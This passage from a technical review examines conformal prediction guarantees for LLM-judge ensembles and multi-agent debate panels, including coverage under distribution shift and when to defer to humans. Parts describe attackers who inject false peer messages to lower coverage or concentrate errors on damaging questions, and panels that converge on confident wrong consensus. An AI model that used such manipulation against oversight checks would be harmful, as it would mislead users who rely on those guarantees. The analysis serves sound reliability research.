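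Liu uses three models (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) as judges to rate a text on a scale such as 1 to 5. Each judge gets its own conformal interval for the rating that humans would give. Liu then averages the lower and upper endpoints separately, giving more weight to judges that have agreed more with the others in the past.

The averaged interval alone has a weak coverage guarantee. If the human rating is 2 and the judges' intervals are [1.5, 2.5], [1.5, 2.5] and [4, 5], equal weights give [2.33, 3.33], which misses the rating even though two of the three intervals contain it. Under arbitrary dependence, the average is only guaranteed to contain the rating when all three intervals do, which gives coverage of at least 1−3α.

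Liu therefore calibrates the average on fresh items. If the averaged interval is [L, U] and the human rating is Y, the score is

max(L − Y, Y − U).

The score is positive when Y lies outside the interval and negative when Y lies inside. The method takes a high quantile Q of these scores and returns [L − Q, U + Q], so the interval widens if it missed Y too often and can shrink if it was wider than necessary.

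The proof treats the judges and their averaging as one fixed function and applies the rank argument to the items. Liu also assumes that outputs from different models are exchangeable. This is unlikely to hold for the three models, but the proof never uses it. The proof requires the weights to be fixed before the second calibration, but it doesn't require the judges' own intervals to be valid.

Liu's method uses the plain (1−α) quantile of the n second-stage scores, which is smaller than the quantile in the proof, the score at position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Liu reserves 40% of each dataset for the judges' intervals, 10% for the second stage and 50% for testing, so a dataset of 200 items leaves only 20 for the second stage. At α = 0.10, the plain quantile is the 18th smallest of those 20 scores, with expected coverage of 18/21 = 85.7% if there are no ties. The proof uses the 19th, with expected coverage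 of 19/21 = 90.5%. Even then, the threshold is the second-highest of 20 scores, so coverage can differ by several points from one draw of items to the next. With 160 second-stage items, the choice of quantile matters little, because the expected coverages are 89.4% and 90.1%.

Both sizes occur in the experiments. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, rated for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance, and the four ROSCOE datasets contain about 200 reasoning examples each. Liu repeats every experiment over 30 random splits with a 90% target. The combined judges got these results, before a further step that rounds the endpoints to valid ratings:

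| How the judges' intervals were built | SummEval coverage | SummEval width | ROSCOE coverage | ROSCOE width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression (CQR) | 91.1–93.7% | 1.09–2.75 | 95.5–96.7% | 3.00–3.81 |
| Regression as classification (R2CCP) | 89.8–90.7% | 0.66–2.44 | 85.7–86.0% | 1.75–2.93 |
| Conditional histograms (CHR) | 82.9–89.7% | 0.70–2.24 | 71.4–79.4% | 1.33–2.54 |

A scale from 1 to 5 spans only 4 points, so an interval of width 3.81 barely narrows down the rating. Rounding the endpoints raised the histogram method's coverage on ROSCOE to 83.3–85.5%, still below the target.

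The low figures are hard to reconcile with a second calibration. Random splits make the items exchangeable, so even the plain quantile should average about 86% on ROSCOE, whichever method built the first intervals. Chance over 30 splits would explain a gap of only a few points, but the histogram method reached 71.4% on e-SNLI, one of the four ROSCOE datasets.

The widths also suggest that the combined rows are averages of single-judge results and so don't test the theorem. On e-SNLI, the three single judges' intervals have an average width of 1.32 and an average coverage of 71.3%. A second calibration should have widened intervals that missed so often, but the reported combined width is 1.33. Throughout the results before rounding, the combined coverage also stays within about one point of the plain average of the single judges' coverages.

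This also weakens Liu's evidence for robustness, which is that the combination avoids the lowest coverage of any single judge. On CosmosQA, another ROSCOE dataset, the combined judges reached 74.0%, compared with 72.65% for the Qwen judge alone and 76.5% for the DeepSeek judge alone, but an average always lies above its lowest member.

The single-judge figures match those in an earlier paper, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which used half of each dataset for calibration. Liu describes using only 40% for the judges. Sheng and colleagues suggested that the small ROSCOE datasets made calibration poor. But the rank proof guarantees 90% coverage on average with 100 calibration items, so small size alone can't explain averages between 70% and 80%.

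### Acting or deferring with an error budget

For early stopping, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* replaces the prediction set with a bound on the probability that the system acts on a wrong answer. The user sets a budget β for this probability over all questions, including those that go to a human.

After each round t, the method reduces the debate to a *state* of two numbers: the highest pooled probability and its lead over the second-highest. It then looks up the k calibration debates whose states at the same round were most similar, and computes the share q̂ₖ in which the leading answer was correct. This share may be too optimistic, so the method subtracts two allowances:

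L = max over k of [ q̂ₖ − bₖ − √( ln(T·m/δ) / (2k) ) ]

T is the number of rounds and m the number of neighbourhood sizes that the method tries. The term bₖ allows for the fact that similar debates are not identical. The square root allows for chance in a sample of k debates, and δ is the probability that this allowance fails somewhere. If L is at least 1−γ, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the last round the system defers to a human. (The paper writes α for γ, which is a different quantity from the miscoverage α.)

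The bound must hold at whichever round the debate stops. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations can stray from its expected value, and divides δ equally among all T·m combinations of round and neighbourhood size. This resembles dividing α among debate rounds, but it loosens the bound much less because the number of combinations appears only inside a logarithm. With δ = 0.03 and k = 512, covering all 12 combinations raises the chance allowance from 0.059 to 0.076.

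The budget then has three parts, β = δ + γ + ε. When the bound holds and the system acts, the probability of a wrong answer given only the state is at most γ. The term ε covers relevant information that the two-number state leaves out.

The method relies on assumptions that split-conformal prediction doesn't make. The paper permits calibration items that are merely exchangeable, but the Hoeffding step treats the correctness of neighbouring debates as independent once their states are known. A reference database that was out of date throughout calibration would violate this by making neighbouring debates err together. The allowance bₖ must also be large enough. By default, the method estimates it from 20% of the calibration data by fitting a smooth curve and measuring how much the predicted accuracy varies between similar states. Doubling this estimate reduced the share of automatic actions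 by only 1 to 3 percentage points on the datasets where the method acted regularly.

The assumption about ε is the most doubtful. It requires that, whenever the state indicates reliability, knowing the complete debate record would never lower the probability of a correct answer by more than ε, which the experiments set to 0.02. But the record usually reveals the question, and a multiple-choice question has one fixed answer, so the probability that the panel is correct given the record is either 0 or 1. Any confident mistake then violates the condition. Because the decision to stop depends only on the states seen so far, the proof could use a weaker and far more plausible assumption, that the earlier states add little information about correctness beyond the current one.

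In the experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks for four rounds. The results are averages over ten random splits:

| Benchmark | Panel error after round 4 | Budget β | Questions acted on | Accuracy when acting | Wrong actions, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% | 4.4% |
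| ARC-Challenge (science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% | 2.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% | 9.4% |

The paper emphasises that the method used only 9–12% of its budget on the first four benchmarks. This is a weak test of the guarantee because every budget exceeds the panel's own error rate, so a system that acted on every final answer would also have stayed within budget. The researchers chose each budget on training data as the multiple of the panel's error that allowed the most automation while using at most 10% of the budget. They therefore roughly selected for usage near 10%.

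The paper presents the two largest budgets as a sign that MuSR and GPQA have too little calibration data, not as safe settings. On MuSR, the method acted in only two of the ten splits.

These settings rule out small budgets. Even if all 512 neighbours were correct and bₖ were zero, L could not exceed 0.924, so the system can act only if γ is at least about 0.076. Adding δ = 0.03 and ε = 0.02 gives a minimum β of about 12.6%, which is more than the panel's total error on ARC-Challenge or BIG-Bench Hard. A user who wants at most 5% wrong actions would need larger neighbourhoods, and so more calibration data.

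The practical benefit comes from acting only on selected questions. On MMLU-Pro, the system was 93.9% accurate on the questions it acted on, whereas the panel was right on 84% of all questions. But a plain cut-off on the highest pooled probability, tuned to automate the same share of questions, was within 0.4 points of the method's accuracy on each of the first four benchmarks. The paper accepts this and instead claims as an advantage that the user declares the budget before deployment and the method uses it to derive the rule for acting.

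## What theory says when exchangeability fails

Merged sets, early stopping and error budgets all require calibration items that are exchangeable with the items in use. Deployments often break this requirement, and coverage can then be below or above the target. Some theorems limit how far a given change can lower coverage. Others show that a modified procedure reaches the target again, provided the user knows or observes something about the change. The information required depends on what has changed.

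### What can change between calibration and use

In *covariate shift*, the mix of questions changes, but each question keeps the same correct answer and gets the same scores. For example, a user might calibrate a panel mostly on routine billing queries and later receive many more contract disputes.

The correct answers can also change while the wording of the questions stays the same. For example, when parliament raises the tax-free allowance, the option that used to be right for a question about it becomes wrong.

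The panel may also score the same question and correct answer differently than it did during calibration. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, call this a *score-mechanism shift*. In their experiments, peer messages that all backed a wrong answer lowered coverage from 90% to about 74%. An unannounced model update or a reworded prompt is the same kind of change.

The user can detect a change in the mix of questions from the questions alone, without knowing the answers. To detect a model update, the user can rerun the old calibration questions, whose answers are already known, through the current pipeline. This rerun will miss an attacker who sends false peer messages only on live questions. A change in the correct answers shows up only in freshly labelled items.

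A change in scoring reduces coverage only when it moves the correct answer's score across the threshold. Hu and Su prove that the loss equals the share of items whose score moves from below the threshold to above it, minus the share that moves the other way. If the threshold is 0.78, a correct answer whose score worsens from 0.20 to 0.70 stays in the set.

### An example with easy and hard questions

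Suppose a panel's prediction sets contain the correct answer for 96% of easy questions and 66% of hard ones. The user calibrated on 80% easy and 20% hard questions, so coverage was 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 66% = 90%. In use, half of the questions are hard, and coverage falls to 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 66% = 81%, even though the panel and the threshold haven't changed. If fewer than 20% of the questions had been hard, coverage would have risen above 90%.

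A simple worst-case bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the largest change is in the probability that a question is hard, which rises from 20% to 50%, so the distance is 0.3. The probability that the set contains the correct answer can therefore fall by at most 0.3, which guarantees coverage of only 60%.

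The bound is safe because it allows for the worst change of that size, in which 30% of items go from certainly covered to certainly missed. In the example, 30% of items go from easy to hard, but a hard item is only 30 percentage points less likely to be covered than an easy one, so coverage falls by 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points.

A user who knows that only the mix of questions has changed can improve on the 60% bound without measuring coverage in each group. Hard questions are 2.5 times as common as before, and no kind of question has grown by more than that. The miss rate can therefore rise from 10% to at most 25%, so coverage is at least 75%. This argument fails when the scoring changes. If a new prompt pushes the correct answer above the threshold on 30% of all items and alters nothing else, the distance is again 0.3, but coverage does drop to 60%.

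### Reweighting the calibration items

If only the mix has changed, the user can correct for it exactly. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration item a weight equal to the *likelihood ratio*, which is how common its kind of question is in use divided by how common it was at calibration:

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_cal(x)

In the example, easy questions get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The new question gets a weight by the same rule, and that weight goes on an infinitely high score, as with questions clustered by document. The threshold is the *weighted quantile*, the lowest score at which the accumulated share of the total weight reaches 1 − α.

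With 1,000 calibration items, 800 easy and 200 hard, each group has a total weight of 500. The old threshold leaves 32 easy and 68 hard items above it, which is 10% of the items but 19% of the weight (32 × 0.625 + 68 × 2.5 = 190). The weighted method therefore raises the threshold until only about 10% of the weight lies above it. The new threshold might leave 8 easy and 38 hard items above it:

| | Easy | Hard | 80/20 mix | 50/50 mix |
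|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each calibration item | 0.625 | 2.5 | | |
| Coverage at the old threshold | 96% | 66% | 90% | 81% |
| Coverage at the weighted threshold | 99% | 81% | 95.4% | 90% |

The proof changes one line of the rank argument. Suppose someone sees all n+1 items but not which one is new. Under exchangeability, each is the new one with probability 1/(n+1). If the new item comes from a different mix, item i is the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ), because an item of a kind that is more common in the new mix is more likely to be the new one. The other lines still hold with these probabilities in place of 1/(n+1). Only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 1 and 4 would give the same threshold as 0.625 and 2.5.

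The result is still marginal coverage, and hard questions are still covered 81% of the time. A user who can tell easy questions from hard ones might prefer to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, which still holds if the proportions of the two groups change.

Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because fewer items carry most of the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective number of items with a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw². In the example, this gives 640 instead of 1,000.

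The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a 90% coverage target. Ordinary split-conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test points from the original distribution, but only 82.2% after the researchers resampled the test points to create a covariate shift. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and using estimated weights raised it to 91.0%.

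To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish calibration points from new ones. If the classifier gives a point probability p of being new, the weight is p/(1 − p). This requires a large batch of new questions but no answers to them. The test was favourable because each data point had only five features, and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the mathematical form the researchers had used to create the shift.

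### Estimated weights for language models

Because questions to a language model don't come with five numerical features or a reliable label of "easy" or "hard", *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent each prompt's content, and estimating the likelihood ratio from unlabelled prompts in the new domain. A tuning constant keeps the new prompt's weight from overwhelming the calibration data. A larger constant reduces the influence of the calibration items and enlarges the sets, while a smaller one risks undercoverage when the shift is severe. The exact theorem no longer applies once the user has estimated and adjusted the weights.

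Weight estimates are least reliable for the kinds of question that were rare at calibration, which are also the ones that need the largest weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that a small error in the classifier's probabilities can cause a large error in the weights. For example, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point roughly doubles the weight. Tibshirani and colleagues' second classifier, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1 about 2% of the time. This implies an infinite weight, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99.

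Even correct weights can be too large to be useful. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one group of items has a ratio of about 21, so any bound that scales with the largest ratio is as loose as it would be with a calibration set about 21 times smaller. With 1,000 calibration items of average weight 1 and α = 0.10, a new question with a weight above about 111 has more than 10% of the total weight, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every option. A kind of question that never occurred during calibration has no finite weight.

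*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) treats the estimated ratio as the practical case. It bounds the error rate from above and below using the error in the weights and any change in how correct answers depend on the question. The second quantity is a serious obstacle for a panel's user, because unlabelled questions contain no information about it. A user who relies on weighting needs other evidence that this relationship has not changed.

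Weighting by question also does not correct for a change in scoring. Hu and Su point out that the questions are the same at calibration and in use, so every weight equals 1 and the weighted method returns the original threshold.

The user can treat some changes in scoring as changes in mix by counting the context as part of the question. Suppose a panel's search tool was down in 10% of the calibration debates and is down in 30% of the debates in use. If the logs record the outages and the tool fails regardless of the question, the user can give debates without the tool a weight of 3 and the others a weight of about 0.78. This works only for contexts that occurred during calibration, so it can't help with a new model version. Hu and Su explain that it also fails against an attacker who writes the peer messages, because the attacker can change them after seeing any estimate the user makes,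 which leaves no fixed distribution from which to compute the weights.

A more direct repair is to recalibrate on debates run under the new condition. This brought coverage back to 90% in Hu and Su's data, though with larger prediction sets. After a known model update, the user can recalibrate by rerunning the old calibration questions, but under attack, the user would first have to know what the attacker's messages look like.

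### Fixed weights and the coverage gap

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about how the data have changed. The user gives each calibration item a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for items that probably resemble the new one, and again computes a weighted threshold. This calculation gives the new item a weight of 1 and treats its score as infinite. The user has to fix the weights in advance without using the data, though the weights may depend on something like each item's date.

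Their theorem compares the real sequence of items, Z, with the sequence Zⁱ, in which the new item and calibration item i have changed places. Let S(Z) be the list of the correct answers' scores. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV(S(Z), S(Zⁱ)), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here d_TV is the total variation distance. If the items are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the guarantee returns to 1 − α. Fixed weights therefore don't reduce the guaranteed coverage when there is no shift. The likelihood-ratio method, however, loses its guarantee if a user applies unequal weights when the mix hasn't changed.

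The bound depends on scores, so some large changes in the questions don't affect it. For example, if a panel's scores have the same distribution for questions about French law and Spanish law, switching from one to the other leaves the distances at zero.

Fixed weights don't help in the easy/hard example because every calibration item came from the same 80/20 mix, so none resembles the new item more than the others. The distance between the original and swapped items is 0.3, and the bound again gives about 60%. A shortcut that Barber and colleagues offer for independent items, 2d − d² with d = 0.3, is looser and guarantees only 39%. Lowering all the weights shrinks the gap, but it puts more of the total weight on the infinite score and eventually produces sets that contain everything.

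Fixed weights are more useful when the change happens over time and the user keeps collecting labelled items. A natural choice is to multiply the weight by some ρ below 1 for each step into the past. If a sudden change happened k items ago, and the items are independent, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, a user who has collected 300 labelled items since a silent model update loses at most about 5 points, however different the earlier items were. After only 100 items, the bound is 37 points. Declining weights are for users who suspect a change but can't date it, since a user who knows the date can avoid the loss by giving all earlier items zero weight.

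Gradual drift has a similar bound. If each step into the past adds at most ε to the distance from the new item, the coverage loss is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is 2 percentage points when ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. A smaller ρ tightens both bounds but leaves fewer items to determine the threshold.

Barber and colleagues tested weights with ρ = 0.99 on 3,444 measurements of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Against a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% and the weighted version 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the measurements into random order, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, which confirms that the loss came from changes over time. (They used the full conformal method here, but the theorem also covers the split form.)

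They acknowledge that the guarantee is meaningless if the distances are large, and the theorem gives no way to measure them. They think a rough idea of the change is often enough, such as knowing that conditions drift slowly. A panel's user might have such an idea of how the topics customers ask about change, but rarely of a provider's unannounced updates.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

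Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the threshold from observed errors, without trying to describe the shift. The user starts with a working level α(1), normally equal to the target α, and uses it to compute the first threshold. After each question, someone checks whether the set contained the correct answer. With error(t) equal to 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the working level becomes

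α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)),

where γ is a step size that the user chooses. For α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, each success raises the working level by 0.005, which makes the sets slightly smaller. Each miss lowers it by 0.045, which makes them larger. One miss therefore cancels nine successes. In the easy/hard example, 90% coverage on the new mix requires the threshold that covered 95.4% of the old one, so the working level has to fall from 10% to about 4.6%.

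The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T questions, the working level changes by γ times the sum of all the terms α − error(t). It can't wander far, because below 0 the set contains every option and no miss can occur, while above 1 the set is empty and a miss is certain. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which gives

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ).

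With α(1) = α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.95/50 = 0.019. The average error then lies between 8.1% and 11.9%, however the questions, the answers or the scoring change. An attacker can't break this bound as long as the feedback is correct.

But the bound does not apply to any single step. Suppose an attack is so effective that the correct answer always scores above every calibration score. The set then contains the correct answer only when it contains every option. The rule settles into a cycle of nine full sets followed by one miss, which meets the 90% target without giving the user a useful set.

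A smaller step size γ gives steadier sets but reacts more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. At that value, the long-run bound is 18 points after 1,000 questions and 1.8 points after 10,000. At γ = 0.05, a single miss can lower the working level from 5% to 0.5%, and with fewer than 199 calibration items the next set must then contain every option.

Gibbs and Candès also bound the typical (root-mean-square) deviation of coverage from the target at a single step. The bound assumes a fixed calibration set and conditions that vary according to a stable random process. In the ideal case, with no shift and a perfectly calibrated threshold function, it is about 16 percentage points for γ = 0.05 and 5 for γ = 0.005. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) criticises the assumption of a fixed calibration set, arguing that a user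 who faces a shift should recalibrate on recent data.

### Getting the feedback

Adaptive conformal inference needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès leave open what happens when correct answers arrive late or in large batches, as they normally do when experts must review a panel's answers.

When a panel acts on singletons, humans see the escalated items, but the answers on which the system acted may go unchecked. If the user counts unchecked singletons as successes, each one raises the working level, so the sets shrink and even more answers go unreviewed. If the user updates only on escalated items, errors among singletons never affect the threshold. A safer design sends a random share of all items to a human, regardless of set size, and updates only on those. The long-run bound then applies to the checked items, and the unchecked items have the same expected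 error rate because the checked ones were chosen at random. With a 10% share, 1,000 updates take about 10,000 questions.

Researchers have begun to use the method with language models, mostly where feedback is easy to get. *Green SARC* (2026) applied it to cost predictions for real conversations with language models, calibrating on 12,714 data points from short conversations and testing on 29,314 from long ones. The fixed threshold covered 98.8% against a target of 90%, so its predictions were needlessly cautious. The adaptive version, with γ = 0.02, covered 90.0%. *CAS* (2026) uses the method for a search agent whose behaviour keeps changing during training, so the scoring changes continuously. It guarantees the same long-run average coverage, so coverage can be off target during any stretch of training.

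*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) combines online updates with weights that respond to drift in the prompts, and extends the target from coverage to other bounded measures of error. Its long-run guarantee is the Gibbs–Candès bound, which holds for any weights, so an average error close to the target is not evidence that the weights helped. Testing whether they helped would require comparing set sizes, or errors over short periods, with and without them.

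Hu and Su list online methods among the repairs that still need testing against false peer messages. Even with perfect feedback, the long-run bound limits only the average miss rate. At α = 0.10, the prediction sets may miss the correct answer on about one question in ten, and the average stays on target even if an attacker concentrates those misses on the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

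## Experiments that split one dataset at random

Most experiments with calibrated panels rule out distribution shift by design. Researchers shuffle one collection of questions with known answers, calibrate on one part and test on the rest. The shuffle makes the calibration and test items exchangeable, whatever the collection contains, so the rank proof determines the average coverage in advance, apart from the effect of ties.

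An experiment like this mainly tests the implementation. If average coverage over many splits falls well below the target, the code does not carry out the procedure in the proof, or someone has tuned the pipeline on the calibration items. Random splits exposed a problem of this kind in Liu's combined judges, which had 71% coverage on one dataset against a target of 90%. The experiment also measures quantities the theorem does not determine, such as how large the sets are and how many questions a panel can settle without a human.

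A random split cannot test whether the questions a system receives in deployment will be exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose one of the models learned a public benchmark during training. It does unusually well on both halves of that benchmark, and coverage meets the target because the halves are still exchangeable. But the threshold is too low for questions the model has never seen, and the experiment would not reveal this. A similar problem arises when questions are clustered. If a benchmark has ten questions about each document, the shuffle almost always puts some of them in each half, so the test half almost never includes a document that is missing from the calibration half.

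### Conformal Social Choice

Wang and colleagues first released their method, Conformal Social Choice, in April 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate each question for four rounds. From the second round on, each agent receives a summary of the reasoning and probabilities from the previous round, then gives its probabilities again. The method pools the agents' probabilities with equal weights and computes a separate threshold for each subject and round.

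The main data are 8,312 questions in eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark with up to ten options per question. The researchers used half of each subject for calibration, which left 4,158 test questions. They did the same with two benchmarks that have four options per question: LogiQA (8,678 logic questions) and GPQA Extended (546 graduate-level science questions). The code could not parse 0.77% of the 99,744 model replies in the MMLU-Pro debates, and nearly nine in ten of those failures came from DeepSeek-R1.

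Across all subjects, benchmarks and rounds, coverage was 93.0–97.6% at α = 0.05 and 87.6–93.2% at α = 0.10. Each figure comes from one split. When the researchers split the MMLU-Pro data 20 more times, average coverage for each subject and round was 94.4–95.6% at α = 0.05 and 88.7–91.0% at α = 0.10, close to what the proof predicts. Giving more weight to the more confident agents on each question changed final coverage by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

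A second panel, with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen, debated five of the subjects for five rounds. Its coverage in physics was only 90.5–92.6% at α = 0.05, where the target is 95%. For the first panel, the standard deviation between splits was at most 1.7 points at this level, so a shortfall of up to 4.5 points is hard to attribute to chance. The five rounds share one split, though, so their shortfalls are not independent evidence. Coverage could also be lower because the models ran differently on the two halves. Splitting the stored outputs again many times would help to distinguish an unlucky split from a difference between runs and would take almost no compute, but Wang and colleagues report repeated splits only for the first panel.

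### Unanimous errors

The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. They were unanimously wrong on 14.2% of these after the second round, 21.1% after the third, and 23.9% (469 questions) after the final round. Wang and colleagues call a unanimous error *wrong consensus*. The final round had 586 such errors in total, including questions on which the agents agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

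They attribute the convergence to social reinforcement among the agents. But the counts do not show that debate turned correct answers into wrong ones. The panel's majority-vote accuracy rose between the first and last rounds in all eight subjects, for example from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering. In many of the 469 cases, the initial majority may already have been wrong, and the dissenter merely came to agree during the debate. Even then, the user loses the disagreement that could have served as a warning.

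The prediction sets recover part of that warning. An item counts as flagged here if its final-round set contains several answers. At α = 0.05, the method flagged 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%), but it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions on which the agents were unanimous and correct. The results differ greatly between subjects:

| Subject | Panel accuracy | Pooled probability needed to stay in the set | Average set size | Unanimous errors | Share of these flagged | Correct unanimous answers flagged |
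|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 66% | 0.3% | 6.91 | 162 | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Engineering | 80% | 0.5% | 3.84 | 83 | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 83% | 0.8% | 4.13 | 67 | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Chemistry | 87% | 1.0% | 1.81 | 63 | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Psychology | 82% | 1.7% | 2.45 | 68 | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Economics | 87% | 2.0% | 1.65 | 50 | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Physics | 90% | 2.7% | 1.27 | 58 | 70.7% | 8.4% |
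| Mathematics | 94% | 26.0% | 1.01 | 35 | 11.4% | 0.6% |

The third column explains most of this. The threshold is set so that only about 5% of correct answers score above it. In law, the panel was unanimously wrong on 29% of the test questions, so the threshold falls well within the range of scores that correct answers get when the panel is confidently wrong. An option then stays in the set if one agent gives it a probability of about 1%, even if the other two give it zero. Nearly every set therefore contains several answers, and a flag hardly distinguishes errors from correct answers. With law excluded, the method flagged 76% of unanimous errors and 25% of correct unanimous answers.

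In mathematics, by contrast, the 35 unanimous errors make up 5.2% of the test questions, almost exactly the share of misses that α = 0.05 allows. The procedure can therefore meet its target without widening the sets, and it flagged only four of the 35. In general, if a panel is confidently and unanimously wrong on at most a share α of questions, the certificate can hold while the system acts on all of those errors. A user who wants to catch them has to set α well below the rate at which they occur.

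At α = 0.01, the average chemistry set grew from 7.08 to 8.26 options over the four rounds of debate, even though accuracy rose from 83% to 87%. Debate makes the agents more confident, including on the questions they still get wrong, and these confident mistakes raise the threshold. At α = 0.05, the average set shrank from 2.09 to 1.27 options in physics but grew from 3.73 to 4.13 in health.

Across all eight subjects, a system that acts on every unanimous answer is wrong on 14.6% of them. If the flagged answers go to a human instead, the human reviews 39% of the unanimous answers, and the error rate among the rest is about 4%. Wang and colleagues emphasise the ratio of the 480 flagged errors to the two wrong singletons on questions where the agents had not agreed on the wrong answer. That ratio, 240 to 1, leaves out the 106 unanimous errors that went unflagged and the roughly 1,100 correct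 answers that a human would have to review.

On the other two benchmarks, the method flagged a larger share of unanimous errors (90.8% on LogiQA and 87.3% on GPQA Extended), but it also flagged 74.2% and 61.6% of the correct unanimous answers. Its prediction sets on these benchmarks contained about three of the four options on average.

### What the certificate adds to a confidence cut-off

A much simpler system would act whenever the highest pooled probability is above some cut-off. Wang and colleagues tested this with a fixed cut-off of 0.95 and with one tuned on the calibration half. The tuned version acted on as many questions as possible while keeping at least 95% accuracy on the calibration questions it acted on. They tuned a third rule in the same way on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. These are the results on the same unanimous cases:

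| Rule | Unanimous errors flagged | Correct unanimous answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction set with several answers | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Highest probability below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

This similarity is expected because all four rules use the same pooled probabilities. None of them can separate an error from a correct answer when the agents give both identical probabilities. The rules differ mainly in how many answers they flag in each subject. In mathematics, the fixed cut-off flagged 60.0% of unanimous errors and 6.3% of correct answers, compared with 11.4% and 0.6% for the prediction sets. In chemistry, the prediction sets flagged 82.5% of errors and 18.8% of correct answers, compared with 62–67% and 5–6% for the tuned cut-offs.

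The certificate therefore does not make the panel better at recognising its own mistakes, but its conformal threshold does guarantee coverage on any new exchangeable question, provided the round is chosen beforehand. The guarantee does not hold for a debate that stops at the first singleton. By contrast, a cut-off of 0.95 has no guaranteed error rate, and the tuned cut-offs reached 95% accuracy only on the calibration half.

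This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a cut-off can also have a guarantee, as in the abstention method that Angelopoulos and Bates describe. That guarantee may be the more useful one for a user who mostly cares about the automatic answers. Wang and colleagues compared their sets only with cut-offs that had no guarantee.

Conformal prediction also gives the human a shortlist of answers, while a plain cut-off hands over only the question. The coverage figures imply that about 215 of the 4,158 final-round sets missed the correct answer. The 106 unflagged unanimous errors account for about half of these misses, which leaves about 110 for all the other questions. At least 370 of the 480 flagged errors must therefore have come with a shortlist that contained the correct answer, even though all three agents had rejected it. A shortlist is less useful the longer it is, and in law it averaged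 seven of the ten options, which does not narrow the choice much.

### Filtering the claims in a long answer

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a biography or a piece of medical advice has no fixed list of options. Several research groups therefore break a long answer into separate claims and remove the doubtful ones. The target becomes a probability of at least 1 − α that all the remaining claims are true. Claims in one answer are related, so the whole answer serves as one calibration item, much as a complete trajectory does for agents that act in steps.

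Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, had three models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) rate how likely each claim was to be true. Noh and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They average the three ratings, with weights fitted on separate data, and sort the claims from most to least credible. The filter keeps adding claims as long as the product of their ratings stays at or above a threshold. With ratings of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.85 keeps the first three claims. (The full method settles one borderline claim by a random draw.)

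If the ratings were accurate and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that all the kept claims are true. The guarantee requires neither condition. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold at which no false claim remains, then takes a high quantile of these thresholds. It does this separately for each group of answers, such as answers to one type of medical question, so every group gets its own guarantee.

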